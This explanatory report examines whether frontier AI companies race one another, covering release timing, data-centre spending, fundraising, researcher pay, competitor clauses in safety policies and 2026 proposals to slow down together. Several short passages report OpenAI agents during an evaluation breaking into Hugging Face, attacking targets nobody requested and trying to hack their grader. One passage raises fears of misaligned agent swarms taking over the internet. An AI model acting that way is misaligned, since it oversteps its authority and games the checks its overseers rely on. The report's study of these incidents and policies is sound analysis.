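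Even a gap between releases too short to be explained by chance would not show which company was reacting to the other. Anthropic may have brought its releases forward after seeing a rival's, or rivals may have expected a new Claude model and hurried to launch first. Either would produce the same gap. In several cases in 2026, OpenAI released its model after Anthropic. GPT-5.3-Codex came out minutes after Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's September update. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). In that little time, a company could at most have changed its launch date.

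## Spending on chips, data centres and staff against rivals

A company can move a launch date in a few days, but it has to order chips and data centres years ahead. If rivalry pushes companies to train larger models, and not only to release finished ones sooner, the effect should be visible in their capital expenditure. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spend the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from them or from similar suppliers. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the four companies' planned spending for 2026 at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier.

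The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The amounts for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' published results, with Microsoft's quarters regrouped into calendar years. The guidance comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, first guidance | 2026, October guidance | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
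| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 | "increase significantly" |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 | No figure |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | No figure |
| Total | 250 | 413 | 640 or more | 720–740 | |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter of 2026, and the rest includes warehouses. The companies have commented on 2027 spending without giving figures, but Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

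The four budgets rise together, and the companies often announce them within days of each other. In early February 2026 Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, about 50% more than analysts had expected, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). Amazon announced $200 billion the next day. Construction on that scale takes more than a day to plan, so Amazon cannot have been responding to Alphabet's announcement, though it may have been responding to what it expected Alphabet to do.

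### The reasons executives give

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) in July, a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai whether the industry might have overbuilt by the following year. Pichai replied that for Google the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than that of investing too much. Google could use surplus data centres in its other businesses, he said, while "not investing to be at the front" would do much more damage. He named no competitor, but being "at the front" means being ahead of other companies.

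Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more explicit in a Bloomberg interview the same month. He thought there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding and might later find they had all spent billions of dollars more than necessary. He still considered each company's spending rational, because a company that fell behind would be poorly placed in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025 he told the podcast Access that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk.

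When the same companies present their results, they mostly talk about customers. In October 2025, Pichai said, "We are investing to meet customer demand" (Reuters, *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*, 2025). He later told investors that Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown by 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called the growth in AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said Amazon's cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

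Companies' statements about demand are weak evidence on their own, because investors like to hear them. The companies' behaviour is better evidence. In July 2026 Alphabet warned that its profit margin would suffer because it was renting computing capacity from other companies at a higher cost than its own, according to S&P Global (2026). It would not have done that if it had idle chips. Microsoft cut its spending guidance for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so supply was limiting its spending.

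Some cloud customers are also in the AI race. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion. Google can truthfully say that it is building for customers, even when one of the largest is buying capacity to keep up with OpenAI and Google itself. Some of the demand that cloud companies report therefore comes from AI companies reacting to one another, though how much is unknown.

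### Budgets after DeepSeek-R1

The release of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 could have lowered these budgets. A company that wants only to match its rivals' models can buy fewer chips once someone shows how to build such models with fewer.

None of the four companies cut its plans. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year, and it kept to that. Zuckerberg announced $60 billion to $65 billion for Meta on 24 January, four days after R1's release but three days before Nvidia's shares fell, so the figure was not a response to the fall. Meta confirmed it on 29 January. On 4 February Alphabet announced that it would spend about $75 billion, and two days later Amazon announced about $100 billion. By the end of the year Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had each spent more than they first announced, and Meta's total had reached $72 billion.

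Both explanations can account for this. If companies were reacting to one another, a new competitor gave them another reason to spend. If they were serving demand, a cheaper model would bring in more users and uses, which would require more chips in total. Satya Nadella made the second argument on the night before the market fell, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource can increase total consumption of it. The episode counts against the idea that companies buy only enough chips to reach a fixed level of capability. It is weaker evidence on whether R1 raised anyone's budget, because the companies had been preparing their 2025 plans since long before January.

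### Raising the money

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI cannot pay for their computing out of advertising or software profits as Google, Meta and Microsoft can, so they depend on investors. Their largest recent rounds were:

| Date | Company | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion |
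| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, which had bought xAI | $85.7 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $81.3 billion |

The last two were initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares on a stock exchange. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes "oneupmanship" between the two companies' private rounds and argues that whichever went public first would have an advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. The timing is consistent with this rivalry. Anthropic raised its $65 billion two months after OpenAI raised $122 billion, and filed for its offering on 1 June. Within days of that filing, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted. But companies also sell shares when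 investors are eager to buy, and demand for Anthropic's May round was "relentless", according to Fortune (2026). Strong investor demand would explain the close timing even if no company was reacting to another.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November, above the range it had proposed, despite growing worry about an AI bubble (Ruwitch, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, 2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Under the prospectus, existing holders could sell shares alongside the company, which receives nothing from those sales (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

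*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows the industry, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and obligations of $70.7 billion for the next twelve months. Anthropic's public offering therefore makes more sense as preparation for later years, when it will owe far more for computing, than as a way to cover its immediate bills.

In its filing, Anthropic repeatedly cites competition as a reason it needs so much computing power. It describes the market for computing power as "intensely competitive", with some of the world's richest technology companies bidding against it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it, and Anthropic warns that they could put their own needs first. It has therefore begun to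 lease data centres more directly, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do AI research.

Warnings about rivals are standard in a prospectus, since lawyers list every risk that shareholders might later complain about. The leases are better evidence than these warnings, because Anthropic is paying to depend less on suppliers that compete with it.

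### The contest for researchers

Meta made the most aggressive bids for staff after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg approached researchers himself. That month, Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. He said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

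Altman had reason to make Meta look desperate. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta, denied receiving a $100 million bonus. But some packages were very large. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted one worth about $250 million over four years.

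By the end of June Zuckerberg had introduced eleven new recruits in a memo, most of them from OpenAI. Mark Chen wrote to OpenAI's staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and that the company was recalibrating pay. According to The Verge, OpenAI gave about a thousand researchers and engineers special bonuses in August, worth millions of dollars for the most sought-after. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would not match individual offers, because it would be unfair for someone Zuckerberg had happened to pick to earn ten times as much as an equally good colleague.

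OpenAI's pay rise passes all four tests for a reaction. It followed Meta's offers within weeks, an internal message linked the two, it changed existing pay and it cost a great deal. No other reaction in the companies' spending is better documented. It is also much easier to explain than a reaction in data centres, because Meta was hiring away specific OpenAI employees, while a larger Meta data centre in Louisiana takes nothing directly from OpenAI.

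The effect of competition for researchers on AI progress is harder to see. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta gains the effort that OpenAI loses, and most of the extra money goes to the researcher. But higher pay may draw more people into the field over several years, and researchers who move take their knowledge with them. Hiring also adds to the demand for chips. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that researchers choosing an employer asked for as much computing power as possible, so a company may build data centres partly to recruit.

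High pay did not always keep recruits. Two people Meta hired from OpenAI went back within about a month. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, stayed and became chief scientist of Meta's new lab. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division but spared the group with most of the new hires. That month it also recruited Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines, who had earlier turned down a Meta offer that The Wall Street Journal valued at up to $1.5 billion. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate. In January 2026 three more members of the start-up's founding team returned to OpenAI.

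Meta's new family of models, Muse, is expensive to run. In October 2026, Meta told investors that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and that this would let it earn a profit once sales had grown.

### Two explanations with the same result

Zuckerberg's remark that everyone was being rational but might be overbuilding describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by choosing the more aggressive option whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Another possible explanation is that companies build in parallel because each sees the same profitable demand.

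Suppose companies A and B can each build on a moderate or a large scale. The numbers below are invented profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| A builds | B builds | Prisoner's dilemma | Same demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Large | Moderate | 14, 2 | 14, 10 |
| Moderate | Large | 2, 14 | 10, 14 |
| Large | Large | 6, 6 | 14, 14 |

In the dilemma, if B builds moderately, A earns 14 from a large build-out and 10 from a moderate one. If B builds on a large scale, A earns 6 from a large build-out and 2 from a moderate one. A large build-out is therefore more profitable for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both build on a large scale and earn 6 each when they could have earned 10. If the companies are instead only serving the same demand, a large build-out adds 4 to A's profit and takes nothing from B. An outsider would see two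 large build-outs in both cases, but an agreement to build moderately would raise each company's profit by 4 in the dilemma and lower it by 4 in the second case.

Telling the two apart requires knowing how much A loses when B builds. Zhang and colleagues' finding that newer rival models take most of a frontier model's lost market share suggests that the loss is large. However, their study measures sales of models, and a data centre has many other uses. SpaceX owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, yet between May and October 2026 it agreed to sell Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029. This suggests that the loss is smaller, since a company that lost heavily from every gain by a rival would be unlikely to rent it chips.

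Real budgets can also be any size, so a company that reacts to a rival should adjust its own budget a little when the rival's changes. The best evidence would come from budget changes unrelated to demand, such as those caused by a late power connection. Microsoft made one such change when it cut its budget by $5 billion because of late deliveries. In the same round of results, Amazon and Alphabet left their guidance unchanged and Meta raised the bottom of its range, as expected if each was spending to meet its own demand. But the cut was only about 3% of Microsoft's budget, and the other three had almost no time to respond.

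Cockburn and Henderson used drug companies' internal records and found that rivals' research investments were only weakly correlated after allowing for shocks that affected all the firms. A similar study of AI companies would need budgets that separate chips for training from chips for serving customers, figures on idle capacity, and the papers that boards saw when they approved the spending. The companies publish almost none of this. Anthropic's prospectus gives a partial breakdown. The company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Existing demand therefore explains only a small part of this spending, and the rest is a bet on future models, which might be aimed at customers, rivals or both.

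### Debt and long contracts

Even if companies started building because of their rivals, they might not stop when their rivals did. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with payments running to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half is due before the end of 2030. Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion of the total to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although Sean points out that it pays only as they deliver that capacity.

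Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warns in the filing that to pay for the commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate it would take in about $67 billion in a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it owes over the next twelve months, which doesn't include staff pay.

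If OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic would still owe the money for its chips and have to sell enough to cover it. A frontier model loses most of its market share within months, so Anthropic would have to keep releasing better ones. Using the chips would also cost little more than leaving them idle, because Anthropic would be paying for them anyway. In Richardson's terms, effort that began as a reaction to rivals (k) has become self-driven growth (g), and expense (a) restrains it less until the contracts run out.

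The suppliers are in a similar position. Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and its servers generally last six years, so those it buys now have to keep earning money into the early 2030s to cover their cost. It had also recently raised $100 billion in debt, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*, and has to repay it even if the race slows. Across the four largest spenders, free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

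These obligations commit a company to earning revenue, but not necessarily to training ever larger models. Anthropic could use more of its capacity to serve customers and less for research, though it would risk losing those customers to better models. It could also give up some capacity. About $213.8 billion of its commitments carried conditions or termination rights in early November, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Either side can end Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

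## Safety rules that depend on what competitors do

Release dates and budgets can have several explanations, but a few companies have stated in their frontier safety policies how they might react to a less careful competitor. These policies list dangerous abilities that a company's models might develop and the safeguards the company will apply if they do. Companies wrote them voluntarily and revise them often. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all take competitors' conduct into account, in different ways.

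### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2*, published on 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" ability in one of these areas significantly increases an existing risk, and one with "Critical" ability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model, or continue developing a Critical one, without sufficient safeguards.

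There is an exception for "marginal risk", the risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
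- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this.

In its short announcement, OpenAI mentioned only a competitor's release of such a model, so the clause itself is somewhat broader.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it assesses a model's safeguards. If a dangerous ability is already widely available, the panel could accept weaker safeguards for a new model without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

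The April 2025 clause appears to be still in force, although Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting the framework. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time and still linked to the 2025 framework, which it had expected to update before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, has no matching exception in its rules for accepting risk.

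### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. But a footnote said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

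On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The new version sets out the safeguards Anthropic plans to maintain whatever others do, such as its current protections against the misuse of models to make biological weapons. It separately sets out more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

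Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July and explains why competitors' conduct matters to its safety rules. It says that total risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

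This is some of the strongest evidence that a frontier company has reacted to its rivals. Anthropic changed a central promise and gave competition as a reason, despite the embarrassment. But it was reacting to a situation it fears, which it writes "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. McNamara described this kind of reaction to a prospect in 1967.

Anthropic also had a reason to revise the policy that was unrelated to competition. It had found that it could not say far in advance which tests would reveal a dangerous model or which safeguards would be enough, and it now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid. This does not explain why it made parts of the policy depend on what competitors do.

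An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
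- **Competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its own models if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI's contribution to research.

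None of the three commitments covers the hardest case, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it. The second commitment resembles the joint slowdown that company leaders proposed in late 2026, because it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful.

### Google DeepMind's comparisons

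Google DeepMind's framework has no separate clause for careless competitors. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, the company writes that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It went further in February 2025, warning in the document AGORA archived as *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* that whether it adopted the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar measures. The introduction to the current version no longer includes that warning.

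Google now considers competitors as part of its ordinary risk assessment. When it decides whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if those models are as capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security against theft than it recommends, for example if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

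Google does not list competitors' safeguards among the reasons for accepting weaker protections on the use of models that can speed up AI research or might escape human control. That makes sense because, although an attacker can get around Google's safeguards by switching to a rival's model, a rival's poorly controlled model does not make Google's any safer. On theft, however, Google recommends very strong security for a model that could automate its researchers' work, and adds that the whole field must adopt it.

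### Who decides and what the public learns

| Company | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a person he designates, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse the decision. | That it has relaxed a requirement, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve. | How its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation |
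| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function", which it does not name | Nothing specific about the comparison. It aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that it has not reduced. |

OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a decision, because its leaders may act without the group. Anthropic requires the most approval and explanation. However, its disclosure rules apply only if it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by citing competitors' risks. It publishes the explanation in a Risk Report every three to six months and can withhold sensitive parts. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds Google's governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

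### Whether any company has used a clause

No company appears to have publicly invoked one of these exceptions. OpenAI would have had to announce it, and Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation had not arisen. Google is harder to judge because it can give weight to a competitor's weak safeguards without telling anyone.

OpenAI's new model Astra would have been an obvious occasion to use the clause if a competitor had been careless, but the company tightened its controls instead. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and testing, which adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. Shortly before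 the announcement, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events as signs of growing risk. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to be careful, whatever its competitors were doing.

Companies can also relax their rules by rewriting them, which is simpler than invoking an exception. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks under the framework, arguing that society as a whole had to deal with many of the risks and that they did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. The change did not depend on a competitor acting carelessly, and Anthropic likewise replaced its earlier promise without using the exception in its footnote.

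### Evidence of shortened testing

A company could keep its written rules and still spend less time on testing. The most specific account of shortened testing still describes a nine-day safety assessment of GPT-4o in May 2024, and OpenAI disputes that account.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, when previously they had been given several months. The paper's sources, eight people familiar with the testing, blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

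OpenAI confirmed part of this account in the framework it published that month. It wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower investigations by experts when its advisory group asked for more evidence. It said the faster releases came from advances in reasoning models, which can gain new abilities with less training. The framework is good evidence that the pace of releases changed how OpenAI tests its models, but only the anonymous sources attribute that pace to competitors. Automated tests can also take less time without being worse.

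A company may also have reasons other than haste for testing less often. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six months of accumulated improvements. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly or improving their methods.

No comparable insider account ties a shortened test in 2026 to a particular rival. OpenAI released Astra in the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google released new models, and 27 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. That is little time to test safeguards for a new level of danger, but OpenAI had begun strengthening them before the rating was certain, and nobody has shown that the other launches affected Astra's release date.

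### The argument over these clauses

The case for competitor clauses is that one company's restraint may hurt its business and achieve little. If a person planning an attack can get the same help from a careless company, strict safeguards at other companies mainly inconvenience honest customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes that a fixed standard gives consistency and a clear benchmark but could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic adds that a careful company that falls behind loses its influence over the technology.

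That second argument depends on whether the good the careful company does by staying at the frontier outweighs the harm of hurrying the others, and it is not obvious that it does. Anthropic's success with businesses led OpenAI to act as if it were under a code red in March 2026, so Anthropic adds to the pressure it cites as a reason for its own policy. Researchers can use mathematical models of the race to work out when one company's restraint lowers the total risk.

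The case against these clauses is that if every company has one, the least careful company sets the standard for all. In an invented example, three companies block 95% of dangerous requests and a fourth, whose model is equally capable, blocks 40%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the three might lower its figure to 45%. Each would still be more protective than the fourth company, and could argue that the change hardly raises the overall risk because attackers can already use that company's model.

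If the fourth company later improves to 95%, attackers will turn to the other three, which block only 45%. If those three had kept their original safeguards, all four would now block 95%. The fourth company's improvement would require OpenAI to raise its safeguards again, because the clause requires it to remain more protective than the other developer. But the clause sets no deadline, so attackers could exploit the gap in the meantime. The clause also gives an already careless company no reason to change. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it, and named Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, among those who responded to the new framework.

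OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to avoid a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's conditions would help prevent one if it applied them strictly, particularly the condition on overall risk. But a company has to judge its competitors' safeguards, many of which are secret, and it benefits from finding them weak. Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough information to tell whether one of the situations it describes applies.

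Competitor clauses also make promises less useful to other companies, because a rival can't base its plans on a commitment that depends on private judgements as it could on a firm commitment to pause. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. However, if Anthropic was never going to pause alone, the promise to do so in its old policy would have misled everyone who relied on it.

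### Companies copying one another's safety practices

Companies have also imitated their competitors' precautions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, OpenAI the second in December, and Google DeepMind the third in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

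Some of the copying is explicit. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced two kinds of internal report, one on what a model can do and one on whether its safeguards are adequate. Six months later OpenAI adopted reports with nearly the same names and acknowledged the parallel in a footnote. In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's policy with helping to shape the criteria it uses to decide which dangers to track. These acknowledgements are better evidence of imitation than similar wording alone, because a company gains little by crediting a competitor.

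At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety policies, so some of the twelve may have been keeping that promise rather than following Anthropic. A published policy is also much easier to copy than the testing, security and delays it describes. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguards is also limited, since it covers only measures that would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor.

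## The 2026 proposals by company leaders to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. In 2023 Sundar Pichai had dismissed the idea of a pause by asking what it would mean "if others aren't doing that". By the end of November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a plan intended to solve the problem that other companies might not pause.

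The proposals are a test of the action-reaction explanation. A company that hurries only because its rivals do should accept a limit that applies to every company, even if it would not adopt the same limit alone.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down partly because companies competing for business can end up in a "race to the bottom" that makes AI more dangerous. But two other developments had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable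 swarm of agents, just as badly misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

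1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

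Only the first step bound Anthropic, which adopted it at once and asked governments to require it of other companies. Embedded evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves, but they could give a company better grounds for believing a rival's promises than guessing about safeguards it cannot see.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella "said yes within hours" to Dario Amodei's essay, according to Michael Parekh's 2026 newsletter article *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia profits from fast growth, disagreed, and Washington called the warnings a hoax. Supporting the essay did not commit the other executives to a specific slowdown, since Amodei had not yet said how slow the companies should go.

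### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories called it "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The accord provides for four layers of safety controls and leaves room for later federal legislation.

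The Accord has no penalties for a company that breaks it and no limit on how fast a company may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is closer to the promises sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024 than to a slowdown. Still, both Amodei and Altman later cited it in support of their own plans. Amodei noted that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman noted that the signatories had agreed to establish safety standards.

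### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut. This time he asked for a law. As Parekh sets out, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have five parts:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
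- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A company could not train or deploy a model above set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

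Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a shorter one on its own, which Amodei calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, worked out how little time this might gain. If six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it from improving itself, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to between 360 and 540 days, close to the lower end of the year or two he had hoped for in September.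 Both totals are too high, because a company could keep using its older models for research while it waited.

The two waiting periods also give a rough idea of how much rivalry matters to Anthropic. The company will wait two weeks on its own, and says it would accept four to six times as long if its competitors had to do the same. The action-reaction explanation predicts this difference. However, Anthropic has committed only to the shorter wait, and the longer one is a proposal that requires nothing of the company unless Congress passes it.

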